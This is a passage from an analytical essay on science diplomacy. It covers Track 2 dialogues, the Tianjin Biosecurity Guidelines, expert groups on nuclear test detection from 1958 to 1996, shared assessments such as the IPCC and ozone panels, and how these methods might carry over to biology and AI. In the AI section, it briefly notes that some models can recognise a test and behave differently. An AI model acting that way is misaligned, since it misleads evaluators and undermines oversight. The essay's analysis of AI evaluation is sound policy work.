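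The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that foreign scientists could influence a state as closed as the Soviet Union because power there was so concentrated. An idea needed only the general secretary's support to defeat the military and the arms industry. Founders Pledge suggests that the same might hold in China under Xi Jinping, and rightly calls this a major uncertainty. Centralised power can help an idea reach policy faster if the leader likes it, but if the leader does not, there may be nobody else worth persuading.

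CISAC extended its talks to China in 1988. The historian Zuoyue Wang writes in *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) that Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who chaired the committee, hoped to repeat what had worked with Soviet scientists. The Chinese partners have included experts from the nuclear weapons establishment and from military institutes that work on cyber security. In 2008 the two sides published a Chinese–English glossary of nuclear security terms. Without shared definitions, negotiators can sign an agreement that each side reads differently.

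The effect of the Chinese talks on policy is harder to trace. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, as arms control scientists on both sides had hoped. It also had diplomatic reasons to do so, since it was trying to repair its international standing after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

### A warning passed on in 2020

Briefings are the most common route, and usually leave no public record. One exception is from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials were so worried that they sent signals through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues. The message reached leaders at the Defense Department, who contacted their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming.

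The calls took place, but the account of the dialogues' role rests on one anonymous interview. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence reports of Chinese fears had prompted him to call. Both accounts can be true, since a warning from a dialogue is more believable when intelligence supports it, and intelligence analysts may have picked up what Chinese participants said.

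### The Tianjin Guidelines

A published text can go to every government at once. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 are ten principles meant to keep scientists' work from serving biological weapons. They grew out of a paper that scholars at Tianjin University drafted and that China and Pakistan submitted in 2016 to a conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975. In 2021 the scholars revised the paper with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies. Gronvall, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* that scientists and governance experts from more than 20 countries commented on the drafts.

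Both governments were indirectly involved. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) acknowledged support from the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The text began as a government paper, went to scientists for improvement, and was meant to return to governments, much as it would in a multi-track process. However, there was no agreed procedure for returning it.

The principles are general. Scientists should know the relevant laws, look for security risks at every stage of their research, and weigh benefits against harms before they publish. Adoption is voluntary and nobody checks compliance, which should have made the principles easy to accept.

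At first, governments seemed ready to accept the Guidelines. In September 2021 China's ambassador sent them to the UN General Assembly "upon instructions from my Government" (Zhang, 2021, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*). According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, many states spoke in favour of them at a meeting on the treaty that year. The drafters then asked the treaty's members to endorse the Guidelines at the review conference of late 2022.

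But the members dropped the reference to Tianjin and several other proposals from the conference's final document, as UNIDIR's *What's Next?* (2023) reports. Richard Guthrie, a long-time observer of the treaty, calls this method "consensus by deletion" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). The reference later reappeared in the draft report of a working group on strengthening the treaty. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence. Iran wanted the group only to "take note" of the Guidelines, while China, which had first wanted "endorse", refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026). The group has five more working days, in December 2026, before its mandate expires.

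Guthrie records no reason for the American proposal. One plausible reason is that the Guidelines had come to seem like a Chinese initiative. China had submitted the first version, circulated the final one at the UN and pressed for its endorsement, while the State Department's role was easy to forget five years later, under another president. A consensus text needs a government to promote it, but if only one does, other governments may stop seeing it as a consensus.

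Gronvall and colleagues, who helped write the Guidelines, point to a more successful precedent. In 2015 the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention commissioned a similar set of principles for chemists, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, and supported them from the start. The biological treaty has no comparable organisation, and in 2022 its support unit had three people. The biologists had to find someone to adopt their text after they had finished it.

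### How a funder thinks dialogues work

Advocates of Track 2 often talk about building trust without explaining how that changes what a government does. Founders Pledge tries to be more exact in *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, which describes seven ways a dialogue could reduce a risk.

1. Participants exchange information and learn whom to trust, which can correct exaggerated fears.
2. Experts solve problems for which officials lack the time or knowledge, in what the charity calls a "diplomatic subsidy".
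3. The talks train people who understand both the technology and the rival country, and whom governments can later hire.
4. A dialogue prepares official talks, grows into them or helps them past an impasse.
5. Contacts continue when an election brings in leaders who refuse official talks.
6. Participants alert several governments at once to a danger that busy officials have overlooked.
7. Personal contacts serve as back channels in a crisis.

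Christian Ruhl, who wrote the analysis, thinks that alerting governments to overlooked dangers is the most convincing of these. A session costs no more than a series of policy workshops at home and reaches senior people in more than one country. It is also one of the few ways a foreign charity can influence policy in China.

The case for information exchange is weaker. Ruhl's example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew enormously after the United States gave up such weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, wrote that the Soviets believed American defensive research was a cover for weapons work. Ruhl suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. But Alibek also wrote that the Soviets were sure the Americans were developing weapons even when Soviet spies found no concrete evidence of it. People that certain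 may discount what a visiting scientist tells them.

Ruhl is more sceptical of the psychological theory, cited by many organisers, that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice. A 2006 review of many studies found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, which means that contact accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Much of this research comes from settings such as student dormitories, and governments' interests can conflict even without prejudice.

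Ruhl warns that dialogues can also enable spying, spread false information and propaganda, and interfere with official diplomacy. The Soviet and East German secret services put money and agents into Western peace movements, and one of Ruhl's interviewees said that Chinese intelligence officers fill some of today's dialogues. Ruhl does not think spying is all bad, because a spy's report may get a reassuring message to the right office faster than a think tank's would. Exaggeration seems more dangerous, because a participant who boasts about secret weapons may fuel the arms race that the dialogue was supposed to slow.

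The proposed remedies are mostly common sense. Organisers should warn participants that their counterparts may report everything, rule out dangerous topics and keep their own governments informed. They should also ask for evidence, question participants afterwards about doubtful claims, and tell officials which claims nobody could support. Funders should choose organisers who are hard to deceive.

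Nearly all of this depends on the organisers, who need funding for the next session and have little reason to report that the last one misled them. Ruhl would also like to compare what participants hear in different dialogues, but admits that the dialogues hardly coordinate at present. Comparing them would help only if the sources were independent, since a government that wanted to mislead could give every delegation the same story.

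### What evaluators have found

Most serious research on Track 2 concerns wars and ethnic conflicts, and few studies cover technical risks. The closest is Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, which examines dialogues on arms control and security in the Middle East and South Asia. Kaye looked for three effects: whether participants came to think about security more cooperatively, whether their ideas spread at home, and whether policy changed. The main effect was to create a network of influential experts who were more open to cooperation. Kaye also discusses limits on the dialogues, including domestic politics and the state of the region, which organisers can do little to change.

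Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar who also runs dialogues, says they can prepare future negotiators, supply ideas for the negotiations, and help create a political climate in which negotiations are possible. He draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who for years held private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians. The effect on political climate may be the most important of the three, but it is also the hardest to observe.

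*Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, reports that most dialogues seem to improve participants' attitudes, though some of the evidence suggests that the change fades after they go home, especially if the conflict continues. Evidence on the transfer of ideas to governments comes mostly from single case studies. One of the better exceptions is Çuhadar's own comparison of four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues. The conflict and the type of dialogue were similar in all four, so neither can explain why some had more influence than others. Çuhadar found that transfer suffers when ideas reach only one side's government, however well connected the participants are, and when leaders are unwilling to push for those ideas in negotiations. American and other mediators helped by carrying ideas into the official talks, but nobody does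 this between Washington and Beijing.

In a statistical study by Tobias Böhmelt, official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks supported it. Founders Pledge, which would benefit from a strong result, calls this weak evidence. Organisers prefer promising cases, which can make dialogue look effective even when it isn't. Suppose that leaders are ready to settle in 50 of 100 disputes, and that they settle 60 per cent of those but 20 per cent of the rest. Organisers hold dialogues in 40 of the promising disputes and 10 of the others. Then 26 of the 50 disputes with a dialogue end in a settlement, against 14 of the 50 without one. The success rate is nearly twice as high with dialogue, even though dialogue has no effect in this example.

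The same bias affects the choice of participants. Organisers invite people who are already willing to talk to the enemy, so any cooperative attitudes at the end may be the ones they came with. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) reports that historians still struggle to trace the influence of Pugwash, the most studied of these dialogues, because it met in private and kept no central archive. Much of the testimony comes from participants, who tend to remember the occasions when someone listened. Historians also cannot observe what would have happened in 1963 without Pugwash.

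Historians can still trace a specific idea from a meeting to a decision and look for other possible sources. By that standard, the black boxes and the detectors of 1986 are good evidence that unofficial contacts can change what governments propose or allow. They do not show how often this happens, because few people write histories of dialogues that led nowhere.

### Where transfer breaks

Unofficial dialogues do not always reach officials. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had treated its nuclear dialogues with China as a step towards official talks. It stopped funding them in 2019, after 15 years, because Chinese participation had declined and China had still not agreed to official talks. That may have been a mistake, since a year later, according to Ruhl's interviewee, Chinese officials were using other dialogues to pass on their fear of an attack.

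Other dialogues continue without official talks. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met near Beijing to discuss nuclear security, at a centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), one of the hosts. Such meetings keep people in touch, but for now there are no official talks to take up their proposals. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in talks on economics and AI, told NPR that Track 2 can buy time and prepare the ground but cannot fill a vacuum in leadership.

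Participants may also lack access to officials. Organisers can invite people with closer ties to government, who have more influence and better information but are less likely to criticise official thinking. The political scientist Herman Kraft calls this the autonomy dilemma. A delegation of insiders may tell officials only what they already believe. For technical risks, it may help to include both independent scientists, who can find the flaws in a proposal, and former officials, who can get it read.

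Dialogues can suddenly lose access when governments change, since a former official's contacts leave office too. Founders Pledge observes that some American dialogues lean slightly liberal, which presumably reduces their influence under Republican presidents, and it recommends including conservatives from the start. Turnover can also help. David Capie, who studied dialogues in Southeast Asia, found that ideas were most likely to pass from dialogues to governments in times of change, when decision makers are looking for new ideas. Scientists at the Soviet Academy had argued for arms control for years before Gorbachev gave them the chance to influence policy.

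A mandate that required both governments to reply could fix some of these breakdowns. It could also require that both governments receive the same text at the same time, so that the text does not become one side's proposal. But a mandate cannot make a leader want an agreement, and governments that do not want an agreement are unlikely to sign a mandate.

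## Official expert groups: the case of nuclear test detection

Governments that want an agreement, or want to find out whether one could work, can appoint an expert group instead of waiting for ideas from unofficial dialogues. The governments pose a technical question, specialists from each side answer it together, and negotiators build on the answer. The negotiators then have less physics to argue about, and each government hears the answer from people it chose. The method fails if the specialists get the answer wrong or merely defend positions their governments have already taken.

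Nuclear test detection is the best case to study, because rival states tried nearly every version of the method between 1958 and 1996. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, but so do thousands of earthquakes a year. Analysts have to detect the waves, locate their source and identify what produced them, and this last step caused most of the trouble.

### The Geneva Conference of Experts

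By 1958 fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people in many countries, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban. The Americans wanted a way to check compliance before signing, while the Soviets wanted to sign first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the technical side. Khrushchev at first refused because he thought a test ban was a political matter, but he agreed in May.

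The two governments never agreed on the purpose of the talks. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought it meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

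Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to assess whether a control system could detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend nuclear tests. The United States sent three physicists, one opposed to a test ban, one moderately in favour and one neutral. The State Department added only three junior observers, whereas the Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat. The experts reported to their governments, which had agreed to keep the United Nations informed, according to the covering letters in the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la conférence d'experts* (1958).

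The experts soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air and the oceans. They had data from only one underground explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground at some stations should first move down. The experts wanted at least five stations to record this first motion clearly for each event. Only nearby stations can pick out the faint first motion of a small explosion from the background noise, so the number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify.

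The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British experts, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, enough to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on this proposal. It would leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more unidentified each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

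The plan required real concessions from Moscow. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by the CIA official Herbert Scoville for American intelligence officers, lists three. The Soviets accepted foreign observers on debris-collection flights over their territory, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country with at least 30 people in each, and the principle of inspection. Scoville also describes how evidence could persuade them. When the Soviets presented theoretical ranges for detecting sound waves, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of past tests and showed that the real ranges were much shorter. After some argument, the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes.

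The conference left open who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto.

### How new data undid the finding

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told the Soviets that the new data pointed to many more earthquakes that resembled explosions. The proposed network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons, and keeping the threshold at five kilotons would take far more stations. American physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic waves by a factor of up to 300.

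The Soviets refused for months to look at the data. When Fedorov and other experts finally met with the Americans and the British in November 1959, they treated the 1958 report almost as a legal document. They objected that the Americans had not used exactly the seismograph it specified. The Americans replied that no existing instrument met the specification.

The main dispute was over how the magnitude of an explosion's seismic waves, M, depends on its yield in kilotons, Y. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the waves' strength. The Americans fitted the Nevada data with M = 3.65 + log Y, while the Soviets left out some of the readings and arrived at M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but diverge for small tests. At one kiloton, they give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so the American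 formula implies about three and a half times as many earthquakes that must be distinguished from a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year. The Soviets estimated 7,400, which is about what the difference between the formulas implies, and later reduced their figure to 3,000.

Both formulas were plausible. Most of the readings the Soviets excluded came from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth's mantle weakens the waves. A formula for the Nevada site published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 at one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the values from the two formulas.

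In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth (1998) found from the verbatim records that scientists' positions matched their nationality completely. This was true even of Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported arms control but presented the theory of the muffling cavity alongside one of its originators, who opposed a ban. Barth found no evidence that the scientists were insincere. The data were too sparse to rule out either interpretation, and each delegation chose the one that suited its government's instructions. The meeting ended without a joint conclusion.

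American, British and Soviet scientists who met earlier in 1959 to discuss tests in space had much less trouble agreeing. Time magazine reported that they settled on a patrol of five or six satellites in under three weeks. They had even less data than the seismologists, but satellites did not require any country to let foreigners live there or dig up its land. Disagreement among experts seems to depend on what their governments would have to accept as well as on how uncertain the answer is.

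The American correction of 1959 was less accurate than the finding it replaced. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year between 100 and 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero. Romney's estimate made monitoring look harder than it was because he had overestimated how many earthquakes there were, underestimated what a network could detect, and assumed that explosions made weaker waves than they did.

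The third error, overestimating the yield of an explosion from its magnitude, was largest for the Soviet Union. In 1960 American experts thought that an explosion of magnitude 4.75 had a yield of about 19 kilotons. Later estimates were about 10 kilotons for Nevada and only 2.5 for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic waves much better. An early clue came in March 1960, when the Soviets exploded 660 tons of TNT in Central Asia and reported waves as strong as those expected from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, one of the physicists behind the cavity theory, did not accept the claim because the Soviets had given no confirming details. A shared measurement could probably have settled the matter.

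The experts of 1958 had given a usable answer based on a single explosion, but they had not agreed on how to revise it, so when new data arrived, one side announced a correction and the other suspected a trick. The governments had also confused how small an explosion a network could detect with whether that was good enough. Scientists can estimate the detection limit, but seismology can't be used to decide whether it is good enough, because that depends on how much damage a hidden test could do and how much risk a government will accept. In 1963 the three governments banned tests everywhere except underground.

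The failure still led to better science. The US government increased its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold and set up about 125 standard stations, most of them abroad. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

### A private network in Kazakhstan

The next attempt to put foreign instruments near a Soviet test site was a private project in 1986 between the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, during Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. Their agreement of 28 May provided for three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), and raised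 the money from foundations.

The project moved quickly because Velikhov did not wait for permission. When the American team arrived in Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, officials would not let it travel to the area. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who led the project, recalls in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he solved the problem with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, one of the Soviet experts in 1959. They wrote in a memorandum that the research did not need to record any weapons tests. The team set up its first instruments on 9 July. After hardliners in the Politburo objected, Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they drop the idea. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa's *Citizen Scientist* (2019), Velikhov told von Hippel that he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

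The stations measured background noise, recorded earthquakes and showed how well the local rock carried different kinds of waves. High frequencies were of particular interest. In 1979, waves from a distant earthquake hid a small Soviet test of about half a kiloton on an ordinary recording in Norway. When seismologists filtered out the low frequencies, where earthquakes are strongest, the explosion stood out clearly. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces the two traces. The method works better where the rock transmits high frequencies well. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that in July 1986 one of the new stations recorded an earthquake 626 kilometres away with a clear signal up to at least 30 cycles a second. The two teams later set off chemical explosions to calibrate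 how the rock carried waves.

The project mattered politically because the Soviet Union had let Americans with instruments into a region it had kept closed, though none of this proved that the Soviets would obey a test ban. Von Hippel judged in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that this access probably had more effect than the testing halt. It helped win the vote in the House of Representatives in August 1986, but Congress dropped the measure that autumn in negotiations between the two chambers. The Reagan administration did not join the halt, and Gorbachev allowed tests to resume in February 1987.

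The project's effect on official talks is less clear. The Reagan administration's priority was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons and which the United States had not ratified. American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Much of the suspicion came from the difference in rock between the test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Under later formulas for the two sites, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan produces a magnitude of about 6.1, which would take about 470 kilotons in Nevada. American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about how much to correct, and measurements in Kazakhstan were directly relevant to the dispute. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, say that such findings got the deadlocked talks moving.

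American officials did not see the project as helpful. They made visas for Soviet seismologists conditional on a visit to see CORRTEX, the administration's preferred method of measuring yields. As a result, the seismologists could not inspect the station sites near the Nevada test site in 1986 and were able to come only two years later.

### The official joint experiment of 1988

CORRTEX requires a cable in a second hole near the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the yield. The method needs foreign technicians at the test site, whereas seismometers can be hundreds of kilometres away. The Soviets preferred seismology, but the Americans said it was not accurate enough.

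In 1987 specialists from the US and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two governments decided to try out their measurement methods together. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the plan, which the two foreign ministers signed in 1988. Each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own site, and both would measure each explosion on site. Preparations took months, and in June 1988 the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

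The trial did not make the two sides entirely neutral. On the day of the second explosion, before anyone could have fully analysed the results, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX and should allow the Soviets to accept it for routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). Cochran remembers seismologists saying that their own measurements had been more accurate, but does not know whether this is true.

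Even so, the experiment achieved its purpose. Each side had used its equipment on the other's territory and learned how much access it needed and what the hosts could tolerate. In 1990 the governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both kinds of measurement, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December. The private project had shown that American scientists could work near a Soviet test site, but the two governments needed an official experiment before they could agree on terms.

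### The Group of Scientific Experts

A slower effort had been under way in Geneva since 22 July 1976, when the UN-linked disarmament conference there acted on a Swedish proposal and set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect earthquakes and explosions and tell them apart. The group could design a network and estimate what the network would detect, but its mandate barred it from judging whether this was adequate for verifying a test ban. The governments had now separated the questions of capability and adequacy, which they had mixed up in 1958.

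The group usually met twice a year. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish seismologist, chaired its 31st session in February 1991, according to a progress report of the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Experts from countries including Iran, Pakistan, Egypt, the Soviet Union and the United States attended a session later that year. Countries outside the conference could also send experts.

Between sessions the members ran three large trials, each of which changed the design.

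- **The first trial** lasted from October to December 1984, with about 75 stations in 37 countries. Stations sent in measurements such as the arrival times and strengths of waves, over the network that weather services use to exchange data. It showed that countries could pool data routinely, but analysts who had only these numbers often could not tell which signals belonged to the same event.
- **The second trial** ran for six weeks in April, May and June 1991, with about 60 stations in 34 countries. Stations now also sent recordings of the waves themselves. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analysed them in parallel and had to reconcile their results, which proved slow and laborious.
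- **The third trial** began in January 1995 and involved dozens of countries. It used a single data centre near Washington. Some stations sent data continuously, while others kept their recordings until the centre asked for them.

When governments began negotiating a comprehensive ban in January 1994, they could therefore start with a design that many of their own experts had helped test. Several of these experts advised the negotiators. The 1996 treaty adopted the single data centre and the two kinds of station. It provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and the total of 170 happens to be almost exactly the number Penney proposed in 1958.

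For most of those years no ban was in sight. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification*, a later proposal to copy the model, credits the group with keeping the idea of a comprehensive ban alive when there was little or no political appetite for one. The lack of appetite probably also helped the experts. In 1959 every figure had implied a certain number of foreigners on Soviet soil, and the diplomats had needed the figures within weeks. In the 1980s no negotiation was under way, so a seismologist could admit that a method had failed without damaging one. The end of the Cold War and a change of policy in Washington, not the seismologists, made the treaty possible, but the group had a design ready by then.

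### The monitoring system today

The International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. Besides the seismic stations, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. All of them send data to a centre in Vienna run by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect. In July 2026, the CTBTO (2026) reported that over 90 per cent of the facilities were in operation. The system has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared.

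The treaty itself is not in force. It has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but it still needs ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, as Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports. These nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. On-site inspections cannot begin until all 44 have ratified.

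The two Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of carrying out very small nuclear tests. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the administrations have offered no evidence against Russia, and the seismic evidence against China is ambiguous. An explosion in a strong steel container may be too weak for any distant station to detect. An inspection might help to resolve such an accusation, but for now nobody can demand one. Good technical work since 1958 has limited disputes to much smaller explosions.

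### Carrying the method over to biology and AI

Test detection had some advantages as a subject for experts. Two countries can measure an explosion's yield independently and compare their results. Seismic stations record earthquakes every day, so operators quickly notice when one is faulty. Countries would also run many of the instruments anyway to study earthquakes. The successful efforts added joint trials, so nobody had to accept a rival's figures on trust. The Group of Scientific Experts also had almost twenty years to do its work.

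Biology has no equivalent of explosive yield, because instruments cannot measure a laboratory's purpose. In 1992 and 1993 a government expert group, VEREX, examined 21 possible ways to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, from satellite images to inspections. It found that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. Negotiators then worked on a protocol for more than six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. VEREX could say what a measure might reveal, but it could not estimate how often the whole system would miss a weapons programme, and so had no figure comparable to a detection threshold.

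Expert groups could do more with narrower biological questions, such as whether two governments' laboratories can recognise an engineered virus. A third country could, for example, send both governments the same hundred coded samples, including twenty with genetic changes made in a laboratory. Each side would report which samples it suspected, and the organiser would count the misses and false alarms. Between these joint trials, the laboratories could practise on natural outbreaks, much as seismologists practise on earthquakes. These trials would not show either government what the other was doing in its own laboratories.

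For AI, experts would first have to decide what to detect. One candidate is a very large training run, which uses a measurable number of calculations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so any threshold soon becomes out of date. This resembles the problem with Kazakhstan's rock, where the same seismic reading corresponded to a different size of explosion than it did elsewhere. For AI, the relationship between calculations and ability also changes from year to year.

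Another candidate is a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen. This measurement depends on the tester's skill. The yield of an explosion is the same whoever measures it, but a model may fail a test when given simple instructions and pass it when given better ones or extra software tools. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers were not skilled enough to bring it out. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently. AI experts could disagree about which attempts to count, as the experts of 1959 disagreed about which readings to leave out.

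Joint trials could reduce this problem. American and Chinese specialists could run the same tests on the same openly available model, compare their scores and look for the causes of any difference, without revealing anything about their secret models. If the two teams could not get similar results, negotiators would know not to base an agreement on that test. Similar results would give each government some reason to believe the other's reports about models it cannot see, though only as far as it trusts the other to report honestly.

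It is harder to give an AI expert group the time it needs. If it took as long as the seismologists did, it would report on systems no longer in use. Even a year-old finding may rest on models as unrepresentative as the single explosion available in 1958. The mandate could partly address this by giving every finding an expiry date and stating in advance who may reopen it and with what kind of evidence. Both sides could then treat new results as routine rather than as a breach of faith.

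Governments may also appoint experts mainly to protect their own positions. After a roundtable on a planned group on bomb materials, BASIC (2013), a nuclear policy think tank, reported that similar groups had tended towards the lowest common denominator and that closer government involvement may make a group less productive. The 1959 meeting fits this warning well, because senior American officials wrote their scientists' terms of reference only days before it began. The Group of Scientific Experts fits it less well, because although governments appointed its members too, they gave it a narrow task and left it alone for long periods. A group on AI may not be left alone as much early on if governments appoint it only after negotiations have begun.

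## Shared scientific assessments

Unlike expert groups, scientific assessments cover a whole risk at regular intervals, whether or not anyone is negotiating about it. Rival countries can both cite an assessment without having to accept figures from each other's scientists, because experts from both countries helped to write it or at least had a chance to correct it.

### From mandate to negotiation

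Governments first agree on a mandate that fixes the subject and the schedule. For example, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the UN panel on AI, created in August 2025, to non-military matters and calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year.

Governments, sometimes alongside scientific bodies, nominate authors, and a chair or committee chooses from the nominees. A government finds it harder to dismiss a report as foreign propaganda if its own citizens helped write it.

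The experts who write shared scientific assessments review published research and usually do no experiments of their own. They need a common way to express uncertainty, because a word like "likely" can mean different odds to different readers. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent.

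Outside specialists review the draft, and governments often do too. The first volume of the IPCC's latest full assessment had 234 authors, who received more than 78,000 comments. The main designs differ most in whether governments approve the reviewed text or leave the final decision to the authors. Negotiators then need an occasion to use the report, such as a meeting that has it on the agenda or a treaty that obliges them to consider it.

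### Approval line by line

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Its member governments agree on the outline of each report, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Their delegates then meet with the lead authors and go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until nobody objects. The authors can refuse any change that contradicts the report's chapters, which should keep false statements out of the summary, but governments can still have true ones removed.

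Government delegates do delete material from the summaries of scientific assessments. In Berlin in 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared others would use against them in the coming climate talks. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Governments should find it harder to dispute a summary they have approved. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave the negotiators of the 1992 climate convention a common starting point. Countries also count their emissions with IPCC methods, without which nobody could compare their pledges. Global emissions have kept rising, but mainly because of cost and politics, and few governments now blame uncertain science.

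Approval doesn't bind governments for long. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the report. Governments later had a similar dispute over whether to "endorse" the Tianjin Guidelines. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and 65 other organisations. American scientists can still take part as authors, but the summaries will no longer carry their government's approval, which the slow procedure was mainly meant to secure.

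The procedure is certainly slow. The last full cycle began in 2015 and ended in 2023.

### Ozone and a treaty that can be adjusted

The strongest case for shared assessments comes from those behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, several national bodies published their own estimates of ozone loss, and governments could choose the one that suited them. In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. Negotiators could then argue about policy using the same account of the chemistry.

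Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which a British team had reported in 1985. The treaty initially required industrial countries only to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. But it also required governments to reassess these limits at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. If governments could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The new limits would then bind every member without further ratification.

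The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels first reported in 1989. In 1990 governments agreed that industrial countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Unlike the Geneva experts of 1958, the protocol's members expected new data and knew when they would discuss it.

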